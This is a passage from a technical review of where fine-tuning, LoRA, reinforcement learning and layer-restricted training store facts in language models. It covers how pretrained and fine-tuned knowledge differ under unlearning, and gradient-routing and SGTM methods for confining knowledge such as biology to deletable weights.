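The training objective mattered more. On the same Wikipedia text, Billa also used SimCSE, which trains a model to give different sentences clearly different vectors. With SimCSE, GPT-2's slope was 0.849 in ordinary training and −0.006 in the equal-steps control. Billa's explanation is that SimCSE produces almost no gradient in the early layers, so the control enlarges tiny, noisy updates to full size. If so, the flat slope is weak evidence about which layers SimCSE needs.

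The starting model had an even clearer effect on how concentrated the change was. The reading at the top accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and 47% in Pythia-160m, measured by CKA and averaged over the ordinary setups and training objectives.

### Activations can change where weights do not

Even a slope that remains after the control doesn't show that late layers hold more of what the model learned, because changes to early weights also alter the activations in later layers.

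In Billa's own runs with the bottom half of GPT-2 frozen, activations a tenth of the way up the model still changed by 0.091, almost as much as in full fine-tuning with one learning rate (0.101). Because the weights of those layers were frozen, the change must have come from below them, presumably from the token embeddings, which training could still alter.

The relative change in the residual stream can also slope upward with depth when training has changed every layer equally, because the layers' changes add up. Suppose a token's starting vector has size 20 and each of ten layers adds 10 units in the same direction. Training then changes each layer's contribution by 1 unit. After the first layer, the residual stream has size 30 and has changed by 1 unit, or 3.3%. After the tenth, it has size 120 and has changed by 10 units, or 8.3%.

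Billa didn't test whether the models had learned any facts. A more direct experiment would teach the same new facts to two copies of a model, one with equal steps and one without, then reset or graft layers to see where each copy had stored them.

### LoRA on every layer

LoRA can also change every layer, but it restricts how each matrix can change. At rank 1, the product BA is one column, B, times one row, A. For any input x, Ax is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of the vector B. If an adapter pushes the output toward "Tromsø" for Ada Marlow's name, it can only move the output along that same direction for every other name.

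A low rank might therefore force a model to spread many facts over many matrices, whereas full fine-tuning could in principle fit them into a few. Pletenev and colleagues' rank-1 adapters learned thousands of facts, but they had 96 matrices to store them in. This argument is mathematical, and testing it would require comparing where the two methods store the same facts.

The existing comparisons are less direct. Billa cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, as finding that full fine-tuning makes changes with 10 to 100 times the effective rank of LoRA's. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions a change uses. This describes the form of the changes within matrices but doesn't show which layers store a fact.

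Billa's activation measurements do suggest that LoRA and full fine-tuning change models at different depths. At 40% of the way up the layers, rank-8 LoRA changed activations 39% as much as full fine-tuning in GPT-2 and 44% as much in CodeGen. At the top, it changed them 71% and 80% as much, so LoRA's effects were more concentrated near the output than those of full fine-tuning. However, both methods used the same learning rate, so the LoRA runs may not have progressed as far.

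Kaplan and colleagues repeated their Qwen experiment with LoRA on all parts of the model. At ranks 16 and 64, the model learned about 95% of the unknown short facts, the same as with full fine-tuning, though more slowly.

LoRA did slightly less damage to old knowledge than full fine-tuning. On facts that the model already knew and that were not in the training data, accuracy was 78.0% after full fine-tuning, 81.4% after LoRA at rank 16 and 83.4% after LoRA at rank 64. Rank 64 restricts changes to the weights less than rank 16 does, so a tighter restriction doesn't necessarily protect more of what the model knew.

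Rank matters much more when a model has to memorize dense, arbitrary information. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to recall phone numbers from names. Llama 3.1 8B recalled 0.5% of the numbers exactly at rank 1, 28.0% at rank 8 and 59.3% at rank 64. At the same ranks, Qwen3 8B recalled 2.3%, 55.5% and 100%.

Part of LoRA's apparent limit came from the usual loss. A model that always picks its most probable next token will pick the right one if that token's probability is above 0.5, because no other token can be more probable. Ordinary training still pushes these probabilities higher. Xu and colleagues changed the loss to ignore tokens already above 0.5 and concentrate on the rest. At rank 64, this raised exact recall in Llama from 59.3% to 87.0%, and a version that also focused training around the model's first mistake reached 100%.

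The adapters had the same size and shape in all three cases, so the extra numbers must have fitted into the same amount of space. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the new loss also changed which layers stored the extra numbers.

Shi and colleagues found that switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the set of important matrices more than switching datasets did. This comparison is more relevant to location, but it mostly concerned style, not new facts.

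### Adding facts without disturbing old ones

A training method can also change how new knowledge interferes with old knowledge without freezing any weights. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with self-distillation, which trains a model partly to imitate an earlier copy of itself. They first trained Qwen for one pass on questions it could already answer and saved a copy. They then added the unknown facts and a loss term that penalized differences between the model's output probabilities and the copy's.

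The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, and its accuracy on untrained old facts was 90.8%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing movement of the weights themselves helped much less. The model learned about the same number of new facts, but its accuracy on old facts was 80.9%. The distance the weights move is evidently a poor predictor of how much the model forgets.

Kaplan and colleagues investigated how the damage arises by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. Accuracy on real places fell 10.3 percentage points from its peak after the model learned 10,000 facts about places with realistic names, but only 2.1 points after it learned 10,000 facts about places with codes.

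Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a lookup table, much as ROME does. Each name has a key, and an update for one name also affects other names whose keys overlap with it:

effect on the old fact = effect on the new fact × overlap between the two keys

Suppose training adds 10 units toward "Greece" for Bergadena. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, the same update adds 7 units toward "Greece" for Milan. With an overlap of 0.1, it would add only 1.

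Activations in the middle of the model fit this account. At layer 14 of 28, ordinary training on the realistic names shifted the activations for real places by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. Self-distillation on the same names and ordinary training on the random codes each shifted them by about 5%, so changing the method reduced the shift about as much as changing the data.

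Self-distillation may have put the new facts in different layers, or it may have stored them in the same MLPs but in a form that the names of real places activate less strongly. Resetting layers after each kind of training would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict example answers. In reinforcement learning, it typically writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The two methods change the weights in very different ways.

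*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the two reinforcement-learning models examined layer by layer, the changed weights were spread fairly evenly over all layers, in both attention and the MLPs. The only exception was the normalization weights, which hardly changed.

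Training only the weights that had changed was enough to reproduce the result. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training from two starting models, allowing only those weights to change. On average, the new models performed at least as well as those from the original training, and none of their weights differed from the earlier models' by more than 0.0001.

A weight counted as "unchanged" may still have received updates during training. The models use bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a total change of less than about 0.00006 disappears when the model is saved in that format. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change.

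More importantly, reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the main cause:

| Training | Similar to what the model already wrote? | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own selected answers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Yes | 91.2% |
| Supervised, on other answers (Llama 3.1 8B) | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar data (Llama 3.1 8B) | Yes | 81.4% |
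| DPO, without such preparation (Zephyr 7B) | No | 7.7% |

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues count it as reinforcement learning. Both methods changed few weights when the training text resembled what the model would have written, and most weights when it did not. The models and their training histories differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it strongly suggests that the methods' results differ largely because their data do.

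This also makes the result weak evidence about new facts. A model is unlikely to write a fact it doesn't know, so text close to its own output will contain few new facts. Training on such text may change few weights because there is little new to store. The models in the study had learned to solve math problems or give preferred answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not test factual learning. Even if changed weights are spread evenly over the layers, a particular fact could depend on only a few of them.

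Mukherjee and colleagues found some evidence that the starting model affects which weights change during training. They trained copies of the same model, one with DPO and one with a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME, using different data and random seeds. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

### Training only attention or only MLPs

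Restricting training to one part of the model gives a more direct test of where the model can store new facts. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) attached LoRA adapters to either the attention matrices or the MLP matrices of Llama 3.2 1B. They kept the number of trainable weights equal and trained both versions on Wikipedia articles for 5,000 steps.

Zibakhsh and colleagues' test, KR-Test, gives a model a context and two continuations that differ in one fact, such as whether a fungus grows as far north as Alaska or only in the southern United States. The model passes if it gives the true continuation the higher probability. With the same number of trainable weights, the MLP adapters consistently scored higher. They don't claim that this result holds for other models. Also, preferring a true sentence is easier than producing it unprompted.

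In fact the advantage of MLPs doesn't appear in every model. Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*, trained three models on 1,388 facts that had changed since the start of 2022, such as the name of a company's chief executive. They then checked how many of the new answers each model gave:

| Model | LoRA on attention | LoRA on MLPs | LoRA on both |
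|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

In LLaMA, the MLP adapters were far better, although they had more trainable weights (46 million versus 34 million). In the other two models, changing only attention was enough for the model to give nearly every new answer.

This doesn't show that attention stored those facts. Ge and colleagues don't report checking whether the models already contained the new answers. Falcon and Mistral came out after LLaMA, and their pretraining data may have included more of these facts. Training attention could then have made them more likely to output an answer that was already in the MLPs.

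A smaller experiment supports this interpretation. Ge and colleagues trained LLaMA on 96 real changes, using LoRA on only the query matrices. The model then gave 71.5% of the new answers. Query matrices affect which tokens attention draws on but not the information it takes from them, so they are an unlikely place to store a new name. Training seems more likely to have made existing information easier to retrieve.

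This problem is smaller in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment because they checked beforehand what their model knew. They found that training only attention stored almost no new facts. Their result could differ from those for Falcon and Mistral because of the choice of facts, but the studies also used different models, training methods and numbers of facts.

### Training parts of the MLP

Kaplan and colleagues then trained parts of the MLP separately. Qwen's MLP has three matrices. Two of them, gate and up, together act as W_in and detect patterns in the incoming vector. The third, down, acts as W_out and writes the result to the residual stream. Each row below comes from a separate run that trained only the named part, in every layer.

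| Part trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on untrained old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Down | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Gate and up | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole MLP | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Training the matrices separately taught the model at most a quarter of the facts, while training them together taught it nearly all. A plausible reason is that storing a fact efficiently requires changing both which patterns the MLP detects and what it writes in response.

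The down matrices can store new facts on their own, because ROME and MEMIT change nothing else, and ROME succeeds by changing just one of them. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, ordinary gradient descent could change all of these matrices but stored less than a tenth of the facts. As with attention, a different learning rate or longer training might do better. Still, the comparison shows that a location can hold a fact even if a given training method rarely puts it there.

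The last column gives a reason to doubt that training only attention protects old knowledge. Accuracy on old facts fell as the model learned more new ones, whichever part of the model was trained, so attention-only training may have appeared to protect old facts mainly because the model learned almost nothing new. In Ge and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA, attention adapters learned fewer new facts than MLP adapters and also scored worse on facts that should have stayed the same (46.5 compared with 55.7, on a measure of word overlap with the right answer).

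Kaplan and colleagues' account is not entirely consistent. They write in an appendix that a model can learn enough new facts to cause forgetting when all of its attention weights are trained, but in their table the model learned only 1.0% of the facts and forgot little. The table covers the 1.5-billion-weight model, and larger models may behave differently.

### Training a few layers at a time

Ge and colleagues also trained only three neighboring layers of LLaMA-7B at a time, moving this window from the bottom of the stack to the top. After teaching the model the 96 real changes this way, they asked it questions with two to four steps that each required an updated fact along with others. The model did best on these questions when the middle layers were trained.

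This fits Dai and colleagues' suggestion that models reason with facts in the middle layers, and that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to get new information there. It fits less well with Zhang, Li and Wu's finding that usable facts depend on the lowest third of the layers. The kind of question may explain some of the difference. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the early layers mattered when the new fact was needed in the first reasoning step, and the late layers mattered when it was needed in the last. Ge and colleagues don't separate their questions by step, so the middle layers could be the best compromise across a mix of questions.

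Like the earlier experiment on image classifiers, the sweep shows which layers are best to train when the rest are frozen, not where full fine-tuning would have stored the facts.

Limiting which weights change needn't make new facts less useful. Fully fine-tuning LLaMA gave 71.0% accuracy on the multi-step questions, and training only the MLPs in a few layers gave 72.5%. ROME, which changed the down matrix in layer 5, gave 38.5%, and MEMIT, which changed the down matrices in layers 4 to 8, gave 39.3%. Their poor results may come from the choice of layers, from changing only one matrix in each MLP, or from the way they compute the change. Separating these explanations would require training the same down matrices with gradient descent and asking the same questions.

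Another of Ge and colleagues' experiments suggests that restricting training to late layers can make facts harder to retrieve. They taught LLaMA a larger set of facts as answers to questions such as "Who is the current chief executive officer of Volkswagen Group?" They then tested it with reworded questions and with sentences to complete. The results below are for facts that had no earlier answer to replace:

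| What could change | Reworded questions | Sentences to complete |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on attention and MLPs in all layers | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Full matrices in the MLPs of the last five layers | 91.0% | 58.4% |

Ge and colleagues take the 58.4% as a sign that training the late layers may be a poor way to add facts about subjects the model has rarely seen. But the model correctly answered 91.0% of the reworded questions, so it had learned most of the facts. It often failed to retrieve them when the prompt was not a question.

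Jang and colleagues produced a similar failure by changing only the data, training a model on facts in just one form. In LLaMA, the frozen lower layers may have produced such different activations for questions and unfinished sentences that the last five layers learned to respond only to questions. The two training methods differ in more than which layers they train, though, so LoRA on the last five layers alone would be a fairer comparison.

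## Is knowledge from pretraining stored differently from knowledge added later?

Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, so developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge will usually need to remove pretrained facts. But many tests of removal use facts that researchers added by fine-tuning. In the few direct comparisons, pretrained facts were harder to remove without damaging the rest of the model, but no experiment has shown that the two kinds of facts are stored in different layers.

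### Two differences at once

Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in both data and method, so comparing them does not separate the effects of the two. A well-known fact may appear many times during a long pretraining run, in varied wordings and next to related facts. In fine-tuning, a new fact usually appears in a few wordings, over a short run at the end of training. Pretraining also starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from a model that can already store and retrieve facts.

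A fairer test would teach the same invented facts at both stages. Wei, Godbole and colleagues built the pretraining half of such a test in *Hubble* (2025), a set of open models with 1 or 8 billion weights. They inserted texts, including made-up biographies, into the pretraining data up to 256 times each, and trained matching models without them. Even within pretraining, models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and could forget a text that stopped appearing.

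### Old facts stay where they were

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had been through further training to follow instructions. They used a variant of causal tracing with pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model reads the false statement, and the researcher replaces its residual stream at one token and layer with the one from the true statement. The effect is how strongly the model then favors "TRUE":

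effect = log(P("TRUE") / P("FALSE"))

Du and colleagues mapped these effects for seven datasets, which covered cities, number comparisons, Spanish vocabulary and facts taken from the fine-tuning data. They compared each original model's maps with those of two further-trained versions, making 28 comparisons. The correlation between the two maps was at least 0.967 in 27 comparisons and −0.08 in the other, which involved a version of Mistral that tended to call false statements true even before any replacement.

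These correlations probably overstate how well the storage locations match. Replacing the residual stream at "Seattle" in an early layer amounts to changing the name to "Paris", which should work in any model that knows the fact. Du and colleagues also set every effect in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removed weaker locations from the maps. Even so, individual points on the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

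The experiment also tested only facts that the original models would already have learned. Even the statements from the fine-tuning data were ones like "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". The result is decent evidence that instruction training preserves the way models retrieve existing facts, but it can't show where they would store a new one.

Du and colleagues found that activations from the original model almost always worked when moved into the further-trained one, but activations from the further-trained model often failed in the original. Further training had added new ways of representing facts, while the old ones still worked.

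The weights show a similar continuity. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) analyzed the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. Further training multiplied most of these singular values by nearly the same factor in every layer. But ROME can write a fact with a rank-1 change to one matrix, and an analysis this broad could easily miss a change that small.

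### Removing old facts does more damage

Researchers can compare the two kinds of knowledge indirectly through unlearning. They apply the same removal methods to both and measure how much knowledge each method removes and what else the model loses.

*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison. It tested five unlearning methods by trying to make Llama 2 7B forget everything about one person at a time. The people were 20 celebrities the model knew from pretraining and 20 invented authors it had learned about in fine-tuning, taken from the widely used unlearning benchmark TOFU. There were 20 questions about each person.

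When the target was a celebrity, the model's knowledge of other celebrities and its general knowledge declined at a similar rate. When the target was an invented author, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than general knowledge. Ma and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned knowledge is more fragile than knowledge from pretraining.

They plotted that comparison without giving numbers, but their main experiment, which used the chat version of the model, shows the same pattern. The scores below measure word overlap between the model's answers and the right answers after it had unlearned one invented author, averaged over 20 such authors.

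| Questions about | Before | Gradient ascent | KL minimization | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Real authors | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| World facts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the forget set. KL minimization adds a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set, and preference optimization trains the model to answer "I don't know" instead. The retain set consisted of general-knowledge questions, so it protected pretrained knowledge but not knowledge of the other invented authors. That can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent uses no retain set and still damaged knowledge of the invented authors most.

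The model also forgot less than the 0.08 suggests. After preference optimization, it still assigned an average probability of 0.72 to the right answers about other invented authors, down from 0.99. It had mostly learned to refuse questions that resembled the ones in the forget set.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger contrast in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that takes both images and text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100 invented people and then made it forget 50 of them. Separately, they made the original model forget 20 of 45 celebrities it knew well. Accuracy on the targets fell in both cases. On MMBench, a test of general image understanding, the model lost at most about 10% of its original score after forgetting invented people, but more than 90% after forgetting celebrities.

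The size of that gap is hard to interpret. The model scored 75.1 before unlearning, so a 90% loss leaves less than 8, which suggests the model had largely broken down rather than lost a few related facts. The two tests also involved different numbers of people. Kawakami and colleagues specify LoRA for the invented people but not for the celebrities, so the training method may also have differed.

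Which weights are updated can make a large difference by itself. In another test, presumably on the invented people, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated both the language model and the matrix that feeds images into it, and to 48.8 when it updated only the language model.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. They matched real faces with invented ones and real landmarks with invented ones, and used LoRA throughout. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the invented people and places, then applied the same unlearning method and settings to all four groups.

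In both models, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. Chew and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no percentages. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others severely damaged the model.

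They do give figures for the real concepts, which also included car brands and fruits. The method with the best overall balance on LLaVA cut multiple-choice accuracy on images of the target concepts from 74.9% to 4.3%, but it also cut accuracy on the concepts it was supposed to keep from 72.3% to 48.5%. The method behind the main curves did worse in Qwen. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.6% on the target concepts and from 86.7% to 65.4% on the concepts to be kept, so the model lost about as much accuracy on what it should have kept as on what it should have forgotten.

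### What could explain the difference

Pretrained facts might be stored in different layers from facts added later, but none of these three studies looked for where the facts were stored. Separate experiments suggest some overlap. Meng and colleagues traced pretrained facts, Nief and colleagues grafted new ones, and both sets of results pointed to the subject's name and the end of the prompt. These are positions in the text, though, and the methods were different, so the weights involved could still differ.

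Links to other knowledge are a more promising explanation. A celebrity's profession, films and spouse appear together in many texts, and the model may use some of the same weights for all of them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a version of this idea using only knowledge added in fine-tuning. They trained three models on paragraphs that each combined several facts about invented people, then tried to remove some facts while keeping others from the same paragraphs.

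The score is 0.5 when a model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, and higher when removal is more selective. With the interwoven paragraphs, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. When each paragraph gave every fact its own sentence, the scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14. The facts and the fine-tuning method were the same, so the way text connects facts can make them harder to separate, regardless of the stage of training.

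How often a fact is repeated in training also matters, as Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) showed in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with some people's biographies appearing ten times as often as others'. They then used questions to make the models forget facts such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it retained about 20 points more accuracy for the people whose biographies had appeared more often.

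The invented people all had the same kinds of attributes, so extra links can't easily explain that result. Krishnan and colleagues also found that common facts, which had appeared at least 100 times as often as rare ones, were harder to remove from OLMo-7B. For those facts, it is harder to tell whether repetition or links are responsible, because the capital of a famous country is likely to have more of both.

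Varied wording probably doesn't explain why pretrained facts are hard to remove. When Wu and colleagues taught each fact in three wordings instead of one, unlearning worked as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons.

The remaining explanation is that fine-tuning is easy to reverse. Suppose training raises the output of the two-weight model, which starts with weights of 2 and 0.5, from 1 to just under 2. Gradient ascent in very small steps then takes the weights back along the same path to their starting values. A large model won't retrace its path so exactly, but its recent changes may still be easier to undo than changes that a lot of later training on other text has built on.

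Chew and colleagues turn this into a mathematical argument. If a fact came from fine-tuning, restoring the original weights removes it at no cost to what the model knew before. For a pretrained fact there are no such weights to restore, and they derive a minimum loss of other knowledge:

loss of other knowledge ≥ μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

γ is how far the score on the target fact has to fall, and K is the most the score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move by at least γ/K. The constant μ sets how fast damage to other knowledge grows with distance, and ε₀ allows for a small initial improvement. If γ = 0.6 and K = 2, the weights must move at least 0.3. With μ = 2 and ε₀ = 0.1, the minimum loss is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06.

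The result depends heavily on μ, which represents the assumption that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms other knowledge. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. The argument also leaves out that restoring the original weights deletes everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, including facts the developer wants to keep.

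Something like this wholesale reversal may have happened in the experiments. In Kawakami and colleagues' further test, gradient ascent cut accuracy on image questions from 78.0% to 9.6% for the people it was meant to remove, and from 70.0% to 14.8% for those it was meant to keep. Ma and colleagues' results for other invented authors look similar. But accuracy on the people meant to be kept could also have fallen because people in the same dataset resemble one another, which is the explanation Kawakami and colleagues prefer.

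Some evidence shows that timing matters even when the data stay the same. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) put models through the same training stages in different orders, then applied the same unlearning method to each. The drop in accuracy on grade-school math varied by more than 20% depending on the order. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* found that edited facts are lost more easily in later training than pretrained ones, but editing differs from pretraining in many ways besides timing.

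Links and repetition therefore each have support from experiments that varied them within a single stage of training. Reversibility is plausible, but experiments have isolated it less well, and the idea that pretrained facts are in different layers is essentially untested. The three direct comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations, because pretrained and fine-tuned facts differed in all these ways at once.

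### What TOFU can test

Pratyush Maini and colleagues released TOFU in 2024, and *Co-LMLM* (2026) still uses it. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (*KUDA*, 2026). A second copy, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, shows how the model would behave if it had never learned about those removed.

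This comparison is TOFU's main advantage, because retraining a large model from scratch without certain facts would usually cost too much. TOFU's primary forgetting score uses the truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one. If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, the ratio is 0.2, a sign that the model still knows the answer. A statistical test checks whether the unlearned model's ratios look like those of the copy that never saw the targets.

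But TOFU makes removal easier in most of the ways that seem to matter. Its facts were added recently and have few links to anything else the model knows. The benchmark also removes all the facts about an author together, so a method rarely has to remove one fact about a person and keep another. When Wu and colleagues taught the facts in combined texts, selective removal worked better on TOFU (0.58 to 0.60) than on their other dataset, where facts to remove and facts to keep shared paragraphs. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out another weakness, that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess correctly half the time.

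A good TOFU score is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove pretrained knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A bad score is stronger evidence that it can't, because a method that fails to remove isolated, recently added facts is unlikely to do better on facts that many pretraining documents support.

One alternative is the dataset introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, which covers real but lesser-known history that models learned in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. However, it has no matching model trained without these facts. Another, Hubble, has both pretrained facts and matching models trained without them, but its largest models have only 8 billion weights.

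Researchers could also use Hubble to make the missing comparison. They could take a model that never saw the made-up biographies and fine-tune it on them until it recalled them as well as its counterpart that saw them during pretraining. They could then run the same localization and unlearning tests on both models, and vary the number of repetitions to see how much of the difference in results remains.

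## Can training force knowledge into chosen weights?

Before training a model, developers can choose where it will store certain knowledge, and this works well in small models. They can use gradient masking, which limits the weights that chosen training examples update, whereas freezing weights affects every example. Texts about viruses, for instance, can update one small set of weights while other text updates the rest. This is the most direct test of how much the training method controls where knowledge is stored, because the developer picks the location in advance and then checks whether the knowledge is there.

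### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general form of gradient masking. The model processes each text as usual, but the training program weakens or blocks the gradient at chosen points on its way back through the network. For any value v inside the model:

routed gradient at v = sum, over every value u that depends directly on v, of α × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

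The developer can set α separately for each training example and each connection. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks the gradient through that connection. Suppose v feeds into two neurons, which send back gradients of 0.3 and 0.5. Normally v receives their sum, 0.8. If the developer blocks the second neuron's gradient for texts about viruses, v receives only 0.3 on those texts, which also changes the gradient for the weights that produce v.

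Cloud and colleagues tried to tie the word "California" to one number in the residual stream of a model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 except through that number. After training, the number was most strongly linked to "California" in the model's output matrix, followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", even though they had restricted the gradient only for "California". Adding a constant to the number steered the model toward writing about California.

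A test on a model with 700 million weights gave a less clear result. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. The increase became larger for virology than for web text only after 32 steps of repair training on web text. After some retraining on two virology texts, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The neurons held something specific to virology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

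### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The developer first designates a few neurons and an attention head in every layer for the target knowledge. Each designated neuron's weights are one column of W_in and the matching row of W_out. All other weights, normally including those that turn tokens into vectors, are ordinary weights.

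The developer then sorts the training text into three groups. If the target is biology, SGTM treats them as follows:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Normal | Discards the gradients of the ordinary weights | Designated |
| Labeled as not biology | Runs with the designated weights at zero | Normal | Ordinary |
| Unlabeled | Normal | Normal | All |

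After training, the developer permanently sets the designated weights to zero. The forward-pass rule for text labeled as not biology prepares the model for this by training the ordinary weights to work without them.

Unlike the original gradient routing, SGTM computes every gradient normally and only then discards the unwanted updates, so v in the earlier example would still receive the full 0.8. SGTM also fixes a problem with the original method, which blocks the gradient at a neuron's activation and so stops updates to the neuron's column of W_in but not to its row of W_out. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, some target knowledge could therefore still reach weights that nobody would delete.

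### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, under 2% of the model. To imitate labeling mistakes, they moved some of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group.

The obvious alternative to SGTM is filtering, which removes labeled target text from the training data. With perfect labels, the two methods left the model about equally bad at Spanish. When the labels contained any mistakes, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but left its English worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the SGTM model's English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

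The second experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels. Shilov and colleagues designated one head and 64 neurons in each of 16 layers for biology, about 4.2 million weights in total. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

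Each result is a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means ordinary training on all the text would have reached the same loss with 95% less compute. A negative penalty means ordinary training would have needed more compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. On general knowledge, it lost the equivalent of 5 or 6% of its training compute (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). The filtered models did better on general knowledge than the ordinarily trained model because they trained for the same number of steps and spent more of them on general text. Shilov and colleagues saw much the same trade-offs when they targeted military history and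 warfare instead.

The SGTM model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before the designated weights were set to zero, so most of the final penalty came from the model's failure to learn biology, possibly because too few weights were designated for it. The 99% therefore doesn't show that training had stored 99% of the biology in those weights.

A looser version gives better evidence of localization, because the model clearly had the biology knowledge and then lost most of it when the designated weights were set to zero. This version designated 256 neurons per layer and also let biology text update the token vectors and the W_out matrices. The model learned much more biology, with a penalty of 30%, and zeroing the designated weights raised the penalty to 88%.

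### Leakage into the other weights

Unlabeled target text can update any weight, so some of what the model learns from it will survive the deletion. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to see to become equally good at it:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabeled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

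In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7% (965,000 divided by 144 million). Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. This is encouraging because developers of large models can't expect perfect labels. But the larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of more training.

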